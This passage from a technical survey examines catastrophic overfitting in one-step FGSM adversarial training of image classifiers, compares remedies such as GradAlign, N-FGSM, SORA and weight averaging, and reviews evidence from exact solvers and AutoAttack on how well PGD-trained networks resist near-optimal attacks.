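For a worked example, take a single image and the direction in which FGSM would move it. Let $t$ be the fraction of the budget used, from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (the full step), and suppose the margin along this line is

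$$m(t) = 1 - 5t(1-t)$$

The network is right when the margin $m$ is positive. At the clean image, the margin is $m(0)=1$ and its slope is $-5$, so a straight-line approximation predicts a margin of $-4$ at the full step. FGSM takes the full step based on this slope. But the margin curves back up to $m(1)=1$, so the attack fails.

An attack that moves a quarter of the budget at a time reaches $t=0.25$ after one step, where $m(0.25)=0.06$ and the network is still barely right. The slope there is $-2.5$, so the attack continues to $t=0.5$, where $m(0.5)=-0.25$ and the network is wrong. The network is wrong everywhere between about $t=0.28$ and $t=0.72$, which is nearly half the line.

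Training on the full step does not detect this failure. The logistic loss at $t=1$ is $\log(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.31$, the same as on the clean image, whereas at $t=0.5$ it is about 0.83. A network with a margin of 1 along the whole line would have the same training loss and no failure. The difference of 0.51 between the losses at $t=0.5$ and $t=1$ is part of the gap $g$ between the training attack and the worst case, and one-step training does not reduce it.

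Kim and colleagues measure this by taking the images that a network classifies correctly both when clean and after a full FGSM step, and counting the share that it misclassifies at one or more of 100 points in between. During random-start training on CIFAR-10, this share first rose at epoch 22, when accuracy under seven-step PGD collapsed. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, and robustness returned. It then rose again, and the network never recovered. Networks trained on multi-step attacks never had such images.

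To test whether the fixed step length was responsible, they changed the training attack. It still computes one gradient but then checks a few points along the line and trains on the nearest one that the network gets wrong. With three checks in the worked example, the network already gets the first point wrong ($t=1/3$, margin $-0.11$), so training would use that point instead of the full step. This change prevented the collapse over 200 epochs. Shrinking the perturbations of all images by the same average amount did not prevent it, so the length has to suit the individual image. The modified training was still weaker than multi-step training, scoring 32.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 34.8% for two-step and 39.4% for seven-step PGD training in the same set-up.

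Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found the same geometry in an FGSM-trained network after a collapse. Accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full FGSM step and rose again at larger steps. But when they tracked a collapse batch by batch, these failures at short steps appeared late. The network was robust for the first 140 batches. Over about the next 250, accuracy under PGD fell to zero, while FGSM perturbations of every length became equally harmless. Short FGSM perturbations began to succeed only after that. In the middle stage, the margin must have been positive along the whole FGSM line, and PGD must have succeeded in other directions. The failures at short steps may therefore be a later result of the collapse in plain FGSM training, even though they appeared and disappeared as robustness was lost and regained in Kim and colleagues' random-start run.

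Training on a different one-step attack also collapses, but without any such pocket. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network on one iteration of DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves the image just past it. Accuracy under PGD began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, a much slower collapse than with FGSM. Longer perturbations remained more harmful than shorter ones throughout, but DeepFool's perturbations shrank until they were too short to fool the network, whereas FGSM's overshoot the points that would fool it.

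### A collapse in 100 batches

Most of these experiments recorded robustness once per epoch, which is too coarse to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier with plain FGSM at $\epsilon=8/255$ and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between the last healthy copy and the first broken one:

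- accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%;
- accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%;
- the agreement between the direction of the training attack and that of PGD-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.00. (The measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

A developer who watched only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would have thought that training was going well. Short multi-step attacks were misleading too. Accuracy under PGD-3, with steps of 2/255, rose to 86% on the same network that PGD-10 was breaking. An early-stopping check with too few steps can therefore miss the collapse.

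In finer measurements on three runs, the agreement between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. About 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to have smaller margins on the clean picture.

Pan also kept a running average $\bar w$ of the weights $w$, updated after each batch:

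$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

This average reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs here. It stayed robust through the collapse, with 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10, so Pan could compare it with the collapsed network. Pan took twelve pairs of averaged and current weights saved around the collapse, moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, and reran the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along each line. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its starting value, mostly near the end.

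Both can be true because the training loss equals the worst-case loss minus the gap $g$, as the previous section showed. Along each of these lines, the worst-case loss rises, but the attack weakens and $g$ grows by nearly the same amount, so the training loss hardly changes. Weight updates follow the slope of the training loss, so where that loss is flat, they don't bring the weights back. The collapsed weights didn't have a lower training loss than the robust ones.

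This explains why a collapsed network tends to stay collapsed, but it is less helpful in explaining why the network leaves the robust region. Pan describes the movement as random drift that no force corrects, and argues that averaging the weights cancels it out. But noise that cancels out in an average doesn't carry the weights far, and a random walk that does carry them far also moves the average, only later. The results of Pan and Yao's benchmark fit a delay better than cancellation. In the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights also collapsed in four, 6 to 24 epochs later, and survived to the end of training in the other seven.

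### Resetting to the averaged weights

A simple repair can work if it comes soon after the collapse. Pan measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best so far, Pan continues training from the averaged weights. That threshold lies between the largest drop seen in healthy runs, 6.5 points, and the smallest drop seen in the first bad epoch of a collapse, 9.6 points.

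The timing of the reset matters a great deal. In two runs that were identical up to epoch 18, a threshold of 8 points triggered a reset in time, and the network ended at 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 triggered it one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the network ended at 7.9%. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch, with no detection, brought it back to 50.0%, so the recovery comes from the reset itself.

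Pan applied the reset to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The table compares this method's average AutoAttack scores with those of other methods from Pan and Yao.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
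| Pan's one-step method with reset | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

The reset explains less of these scores than the table might suggest. It never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the underlying method produced those results. On CIFAR-10, two of the four runs without the reset collapsed, lowering their average to 29.1%. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, but it triggered in only one of them. Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The check can also miss a failure. In one run, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while accuracy on the test images under fifty-step PGD fell to 25.6%.

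The reset fails for plain FGSM training. It left 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, about what the averaged weights achieve without a reset, and pulling the weights continuously towards the average left 0%. Pan attributes this to the weights moving in a consistent direction. If they move by a fixed amount $u$ with every batch, the average eventually follows about $2{,}000u$ behind them at the same speed. Each reset delays the failure, but by the next reset the average has moved further from the robust region. Without a limit on the number of resets, the rule triggered 68 times in 100 epochs.

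Pan's detailed measurements of the collapse are a problem for the random-drift explanation because they come from plain FGSM training, where Pan says the drift is not random. The training loss measured on that network was flat, but something other than random drift must also have moved the weights.

### Which explanations are compatible?

Several of these accounts describe the same collapse at different levels. The loss surface becomes strongly curved near the images, which masks the gradient, so the training loss stays low even though the worst-case loss is much higher. Shorter perturbations help because a straight-line approximation is more accurate over short distances. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) is consistent with this explanation. It split CIFAR-10 by the size of the images' gradients and found that the groups with large gradients collapsed first as the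 step size increased. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsing network almost completely forgets features that several classes share, which could accompany any of these mechanisms.

Researchers disagree more about what the network does with the attacked images after the collapse. Pan argues that the attack has become harmless, so the network is in effect training on clean images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular pattern in the input. They argue that the perturbation carries a pattern that reveals the correct class, and the network learns to use it. This is similar to the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw on ImageNet.

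In the collapsed networks of Kim and colleagues, accuracy was higher on images attacked with FGSM (95.1%) than on clean ones (84.5%). A merely harmless perturbation should leave accuracy about the same, so this suggests that the perturbation was helping. At $\epsilon=16/255$, Zhao and colleagues also added a training term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. With this term, the network ended with 34.0% accuracy under PGD-10 instead of 0%, though only 14.8% under AutoAttack. The two accounts could both be right at different stages, with the attack losing its effect first and the network learning to use the pattern later.

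Zhao and colleagues propose that a collapsed network processes the perturbation and the image through separate pathways. They reasoned that training on clean images for a while would direct the network back to the image and so restore robustness. It restored some, but the collapse soon returned. Pan looked for the change in the weights and found it spread widely, though somewhat concentrated in the later layers. Restoring the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. If a separate pathway exists, it must share many of its weights with the rest of the network.

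## Can one-step training be made as good as multi-step training?

Each explanation of catastrophic overfitting suggests a remedy, and trying the remedy is a way to test the explanation. For example, if training collapses because the gradient becomes misleading close to the image, keeping the gradient steady should prevent it. But a one-step method that never collapses may still produce a less robust network than PGD training, and the remedy may use up the computation the single step was meant to save.

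### Penalising gradients that disagree

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion calculate how much a random start shortens the perturbation, which they consider its main benefit. For an image with $d$ pixel values and a step of size $\alpha$, they prove that the average length is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}$$

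compared with $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$ for plain FGSM. At the usual step of $1.25\epsilon$ this comes to $0.89\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$, which at $\epsilon=8/255$ is about the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with plain steps of 7/255 gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the random start (45.6%) and well above full-size steps (36.4%). All three runs used early stopping, however. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw plain FGSM collapse with steps of only 6/255, so shorter steps probably delay the collapse without ruling it out.

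FGSM would find the exact worst case if the gradient were the same everywhere in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close this is to true using gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the box. In one FGSM run, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch that accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero. They also produced a collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies faint noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no such filter in deep networks, and Pan later found that the change there was spread across many weights.

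Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for misalignment to the FGSM training loss:

$$L_{\text{FGSM}}+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is uniform noise in the box, and $\lambda$ is 0.2 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. With a suitable $\lambda$, training did not collapse even at 32/255, though the network classified only 23% of clean images correctly. Penalizing the gradient's size instead worked much less reliably. At 16/255 it gave 13.6% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 11 points over five runs, while GradAlign gave 28.9% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. This is good evidence that changes in the gradient's direction help cause the collapse.

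The table gives accuracy under fifty-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping. Each network was trained and tested with the same perturbation limit. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Training attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
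| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% | 42.1% | 24.0% |
| PGD-2 | 48.4% | 9.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% | 47.0% | 31.3% |
| PGD-10 | 50.0% | 33.2% | 52.1% | 38.3% |

Two-step training can collapse too. At 16/255, PGD-2 averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs failed and others did not. Adding GradAlign prevented collapse there, but it didn't help at 8/255, where PGD-2 didn't collapse. GradAlign therefore seems to help only by preventing collapse. One-step training with GradAlign still trails PGD-10 by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by 10 points on SVHN, presumably because one step finds weaker training examples than ten.

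GradAlign also makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM, because updating the weights requires differentiating a gradient. PGD-2 needs only about 1.5 times the computation of FGSM and did better at 8/255. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, GradAlign took 10 hours on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 8 for PGD training with averaged weights, and had a lower AutoAttack score (17.9% against 19.8%).

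Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked for gradient masking with AutoAttack. At 8/255, it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points to 44.5% for GradAlign and by 2.3 points to 42.8% for random-start training, which are normal drops for this test. At 16/255, GradAlign's accuracy fell from 28.9% to 20.6%. They didn't run AutoAttack on their PGD-trained networks, so the gap between GradAlign and PGD training at 16/255 under AutoAttack is unknown.

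### More noise and no clipping

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in *Make Some Noise* (2022), takes nearly the opposite approach. Ordinary random-start training clips the final perturbation to the box. If the noise is large, clipping can remove much of the gradient step, so earlier methods kept the noise within $\epsilon$. N-FGSM treats the noise as data augmentation, attacks the noisy image, and leaves out the clipping (except to keep pixel values valid):

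$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\eta+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\text{Uniform}(-2\epsilon,2\epsilon)$$

A pixel can therefore end up $3\epsilon$ from its original value, which is outside the range of perturbations the network is supposed to resist. If the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, the typical change per pixel is $\epsilon\sqrt{1+4/3}\approx1.53\epsilon$. These perturbations are larger than FGSM's, yet N-FGSM doesn't collapse at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

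Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SORA* that shortening can't explain this. The linear approximation doesn't cover a shorter distance either, because the attack still steps a full $\epsilon$ from the point where it computes the gradient. They suggest that the noise varies the perturbations enough to stop the network from fitting one fixed length. On this view, training is more likely to find a narrow pocket of failures between the clean image and the full step because the training examples land at many different distances. *Make Some Noise* also reports that larger perturbation limits need stronger noise.

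### Choosing the step from the curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, tries to aim at the pocket deliberately. It compares the gradient $g$ at the start of the attack with the gradient $g'$ at the attacked image. If the loss along the step is roughly a parabola, these two gradients determine where it peaks:

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)^{\top}g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

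The ratio $r$ is close to 1 when the loss is rising about as steeply at the end of the step as at the beginning, and negative when the loss is falling by the end. In the earlier worked example, the margin was $1-5t(1-t)$, with slope $-5$ at the clean image and $+5$ at the full step. That gives $r=-1$, so the formula halves the step and the attack stops where the margin is lowest.

As in "free" adversarial training, SORA gets the second gradient from the weight update, with almost no extra computation. That gradient arrives after the attack, so SORA applies the result to the next batch. It also averages $r$ over batches, replaces the $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant, caps the step at $2\epsilon$, and draws each pixel's actual step at random between zero and $\alpha^*$.

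On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for almost all of training. The adaptive part then had no effect, which left random noise plus an unclipped step of random size, a method close to N-FGSM. Under PGD-10 at 8/255, SORA had 48.6% accuracy and N-FGSM had 48.7%.

On PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of bowel tissue, SORA scored 35.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM and 0.4% for plain FGSM. Removing the adaptive step cut SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draws for each pixel barely changed it (45.4%). The second result weakens an explanation that stresses variety. Kim and colleagues had concluded that the step length must suit the individual image, but SORA uses one $\alpha^*$ for the whole batch. A shared $\alpha^*$ may be enough if it follows changes in the network during training.

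Teymourian and colleagues emphasise that SORA works with the same settings on every dataset, whereas other methods need tuning. N-FGSM did need tuning, since halving its step raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. However, they had calibrated two of SORA's three settings on PathMNIST, and raising one of those two from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its accuracy there to 19.9%. The results on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, are fairer evidence. SORA reached 18.6% accuracy there under AutoAttack, and N-FGSM reached 15.5%.

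### Removing the trigger

If a collapsed network identifies the correct class from a pattern in the perturbation, as Zhao and colleagues propose, then disrupting that pattern should prevent the collapse. They added a training term to disrupt it, and this prevented collapse at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. But the benefit was much smaller compared with early stopping. The best checkpoint of an ordinary random-start run scored 12.6% under AutoAttack, and the best with the new term scored 14.6%. The term improved clean accuracy more, from 54.7% to 73.6%. With the term, accuracy still fell from 34.2% under PGD-10 to 20.8% under PGD-50, so short attacks missed many failures.

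The evidence for the trigger is mixed. In a healthy network, perturbation directions formed separate clusters for different classes. After a collapse the clusters overlapped completely, which is unexpected if the perturbations now revealed the class more clearly. Zhao and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that a separate pathway dominates the gradient, and look for the trigger in the average perturbation for each class. The trigger could be there, since large variation can hide a small consistent component, but the overlap doesn't favour their account over Pan's view that the perturbations have simply become harmless.

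Another of their interventions, a penalty on weights far from the layer's average, made training more stable. This leaves the question open, because the penalty would also limit the kind of weight drift that Pan describes. The 2025 finding that collapsing networks forget features shared between classes would be evidence of a cause only if protecting those features prevented the collapse.

### Accuracy and training time at 8/255

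Pan and Yao give the best-matched comparison, using the same network for all methods on each dataset and no extra data. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, with the standard deviation over three runs, and the training time on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 24.9 ± 0.5% | 18.8 ± 0.1% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 25.4 ± 0.1% | 17.9 ± 0.2% | 94 min |
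| ELLE | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 21.2 ± 2.4% | 18.8 ± 0.2% | 49 min |
| NuAT | 50.1 ± 0.2% | 14.4 ± 3.3% | 10.2 ± 0.4% | 49 min |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9 ± 0.1% | 26.3 ± 0.2% | 19.6 ± 0.1% | 44 min |
| LIET | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 26.6 ± 0.1% | 19.9 ± 0.1% | 43 min |
| PGD | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 21.4 ± 0.2% | 17.0 ± 0.1% | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 26.9 ± 0.2% | 19.8 ± 0.2% | 117 min |

ELLE penalises curvature in the loss, much as GradAlign does, but without differentiating a gradient. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, measured over the whole batch. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations accumulated earlier in training. LIET removes label information during training.

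Whether one-step training matches PGD training depends heavily on which PGD row is used for comparison. The one-step methods all use averaged weights, so the last row is the fair comparison. The claim that they surpass PGD training is based mostly on the row above it. LIET and FGSM-PGI come within about 0.6 points of the last row on all three datasets, and they take less than 40% of its training time on CIFAR-10. However, they are less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, LIET classified 50.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 57.6% for PGD training.

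Newer results don't change this conclusion much. Pan's method with the averaged-weights reset roughly matches the PGD reference, but a run takes 1.05 hours, which is about half as long as PGD training but longer than the other leading one-step methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces FGSM's step with one based on a different measure of length and adds no noise. In the same benchmark, it scored 46.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.3% for plain FGSM, and never collapsed. It used 1.02 times as much compute as plain FGSM.

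According to *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the strongest one-step methods start the attack away from the clean image and penalise differences between the network's outputs at that starting point and at the attacked image. Like GradAlign, this penalty discourages sharp changes over the step, but it needs only ordinary gradients. Pan found that measuring the difference from the attack's starting point destroyed robustness in his own method, so he measures it from the clean image instead. Which point works better evidently depends on the rest of the method.

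The standard deviations are a poor guide to how often training collapses. Plain FGSM collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three of Pan's runs under the benchmark's protocol, yet its benchmark score varies by only 0.3 points. The benchmark tests the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so it can discard everything after a collapse. Three or four runs per method are also too few to estimate a collapse rate.

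### Small perturbations and large ones

One-step training can match multi-step training when perturbations are small, often without any remedy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they compared, including plain FGSM, performed almost equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. Plain FGSM didn't collapse on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255 either. At 6/255 it kept 20.6% accuracy under PGD, while random-start training collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%. They ran each ImageNet setting only once, so plain FGSM's advantage at 6/255 may be due to chance.

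At 8/255, the best one-step methods nearly match PGD training on the three benchmark datasets. They may not do as well on other data, given GradAlign's 10-point deficit on SVHN and the failures on PathMNIST. Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the images as well as on $\epsilon$.

One-step training still does worse than multi-step training on large perturbations. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, GradAlign was 4.4 points behind PGD-10 training, which kept 33.2% accuracy against a fifty-step attack. Teymourian and colleagues report 29.2% for N-FGSM and 27.1% for SORA at the same size, but they tested with a ten-step PGD attack, which is weaker. SORA had higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM (67.7% against 61.2%). The benchmark covers only 8/255, so it does not test whether LIET or FGSM-PGI would stay close to PGD training at 16/255.

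### Does one-step training still need a strong attack?

Most of these methods use a multi-step attack somewhere, even if they never train on its output. For plain FGSM at 8/255, choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD raises robust accuracy from zero to 36%. GradAlign avoids collapse without such a check, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose $\lambda$ using test-set results, and SORA's calibration relied on PGD-10.

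This use of PGD takes little computation. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images takes 10,000 attack steps per epoch, while training with PGD-10 on the benchmark's 49,000 CIFAR-10 images would take 490,000. The one-step method saves most of the attack computation, but the developer still relies on the stronger attack to detect a failure that doesn't appear in the training loss.

PGD-10 isn't always strong enough for that. ELLE's AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 are consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%, but its mean and standard deviation under PGD-10 imply that every run scored above 45%. Checkpoint selection evidently kept a network with almost no real robustness. N-FGSM similarly scores 18.8% on PathMNIST under PGD-10 but only 1.9% under AutoAttack.

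Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, a check that needs no separate attack. It measures the cosine between the same two gradients that SORA uses. In one FGSM run, this cosine began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. They suggest using it to decide when to switch briefly to PGD training, a switch that Li and colleagues made after measuring a drop in robustness. The second gradient is the one a second PGD step would follow, so the check still uses information from a multi-step attack. Developers can use it as a warning that the loss surface is bending, but they would still need something like AutoAttack to measure how robust the chosen checkpoint is.

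## Does multi-step training hold up against near-optimal attacks?

The previous section used PGD training as the benchmark for one-step methods, but PGD only approximates the worst case too, so a PGD-trained network could still have many failures that PGD doesn't find. Researchers can measure how many with exact solvers if the network is small. For large networks, they have to run many different attacks and see whether any of them does much better than PGD.

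### Evidence from random restarts

Mądry and colleagues trusted PGD largely because of the restart experiment described earlier, in which 100,000 starting points led to nearly equal losses. The runs reached different peaks, which lay about as far apart as random points in the box, with angles close to 90° between them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much higher peaks than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

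The table shows how they trained their two main networks and how the networks did. Pixel values on MNIST run from 0 to 1.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Training attack | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2/255 |
| Network | two convolutional layers, one layer of 1,024 units | ResNet, ten times the usual width |
| Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
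| Accuracy under PGD with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy under the strongest attack they tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

On MNIST, restarts matter more than one would expect from the nearly equal losses. With 40 steps, going from one starting point to twenty lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so for nearly 3% of the images, a single start failed but at least one of the twenty succeeded.

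Random restarts also can't rule out a peak that very few starting points lead to. If a fraction $p$ of the box leads to a peak, the chance that $n$ random starts all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=10^{-6}$ and $n=100{,}000$, this chance is about 90%. One millionth of the box is not an especially small region when the box has 784 or 3,072 dimensions.

Mądry and colleagues also took the steady fall in loss on attacked images during training as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem. But that loss also falls when the attack gets weaker, as it does in one-step training, so we can't tell from the loss alone whether training was solving the problem or weakening the attack.

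### Exact answers for small networks

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output $\max(z,0)$ for an input $z$. Exact methods use the fact that each ReLU is linear on either side of zero. Once the solver fixes the side for every unit, the whole network is linear and the worst case is easy to compute. The problem is still hard because $k$ units that could fall on either side can produce up to $2^k$ combinations.

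Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a solver of this kind to find the closest adversarial example to an image. The solver either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists, so running it at different distances narrows down how far away the closest one is. Their MNIST network had about 20,000 weights, with 24 neurons in each hidden layer, and was 97% accurate. For each of ten digits, they searched for the closest adversarial example that the network would classify as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases.

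The solver finished on both the ordinary network and a PGD-trained copy in 35 of these cases. In those cases, PGD training raised the average distance to the closest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances are exact to within 0.001, so no attack can undo this improvement. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training brought the closest example nearer, by 12.8% on average.

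They also used the exact distances to check an iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner. The adversarial examples it found were about 12% farther away than the closest ones on the ordinary network and 11% farther on the PGD-trained one. That gap should have been larger on the trained network if training had merely made failures harder for gradient attacks to find. On individual images, though, the closest example was often 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack found. Taking random steps before the attack didn't help much, but a small step towards the closest example led the attack straight to it. This is what one would expect if few starting points lead to the best peak.

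A faster solver made it possible to check whole test sets. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) first proves that most ReLUs stay on one side of zero throughout the box, so only the others need a binary variable. In a PGD-trained network with 400 ReLUs, the average image had 55 undecided ReLUs and took 3.7 seconds to solve.

The table compares their exact error rates on MNIST with those under PGD. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Four of the networks come from certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

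| Training | ReLUs | Largest change | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 400 | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| PGD | 4,804 | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| Certified | 4,804 | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Certified | 4,804 | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 4,804 | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
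| Certified | 4,804 | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

For the 400-unit network, PGD overstated robust accuracy by only 0.7 points. This was an easy test, however, because the network's training attack took 200 steps and could change pixels by up to 0.15. The larger PGD-trained network's result is a range because the solver ran out of time on 3% of the images.

PGD misses more adversarial examples as the allowed change grows. This was measured on networks that were not PGD-trained, so it is only indirect evidence about PGD training. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD mostly fails on images whose closest adversarial example lies just inside the limit, presumably because few starting points lead there. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its failures lie just inside the limit, where PGD would rarely find them. Ordinary PGD training doesn't aim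 for this, but it removes the failures that PGD finds and leaves the others, so it may push the network in the same direction.

Combining several attacks brings the estimate closer to the optimum. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), a pool of strong attacks found adversarial examples at distances averaging 4.1% above the exact minimum on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues tested different networks, so comparing these figures with their 12% gives only a rough idea of the improvement.

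### AutoAttack on large networks

Nobody can run these solvers on the large PGD-trained networks that hold the robustness records. For those networks, the best available evidence is Croce and Hein's re-evaluation of 49 published classifiers with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy fell more than 10 percentage points below the reported figure for 13 classifiers, including 8 that fell more than 30 points below. PGD-trained classifiers mostly lost less than 5 points.

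The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The last two columns are for AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. One uses cross-entropy, which is the usual training loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences.

| Classifier | Reported accuracy | AutoAttack | Cross-entropy only | Logit ratio only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% |
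| PGD training with early stopping | 58.0% | 53.4% | 57.0% | 53.4% |
| FGSM with random start (Wong and colleagues) | 46.1% | 43.2% | 45.9% | 43.2% |
| "Free" training (Shafahi and colleagues) | 46.2% | 41.5% | 43.7% | 41.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.5% | 71.4% | 37.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% |

The last two classifiers also come from forms of adversarial training, so calling a method adversarial training guarantees little about its robustness. Changing the attack's loss lowered their accuracy by 34 and 40 points, which indicates that gradients of the usual loss misdirected the attack. The same change made a difference of half a point for the classifier of Mądry and colleagues. The attacks give similar results on this network, as they should if all of them come close to the worst case. The result for the network with early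 stopping is less reassuring, because the change lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points. The network may have overfitted slightly to attacks that use the training loss, but the second attack also runs nine times as long, which could explain some of the drop.

Larger drops do occur with PGD training. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with the same early-stopping method fell by about a third, from a reported 28.1% to 18.95%.

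The MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues is a more direct problem for their conjecture. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 88.6%, while the stronger of AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced it only to 90.6%. Square Attack was also the strongest component on seven other MNIST classifiers. By the warning signs listed earlier, this suggests some gradient masking. Resisting gradient attacks is therefore not enough, although this doesn't contradict the conjecture as they worded it, which covers only gradient attacks. Their own evaluation missed few failures, since the full AutoAttack gave 88.5%, less than a point below the 89.3% they had found.

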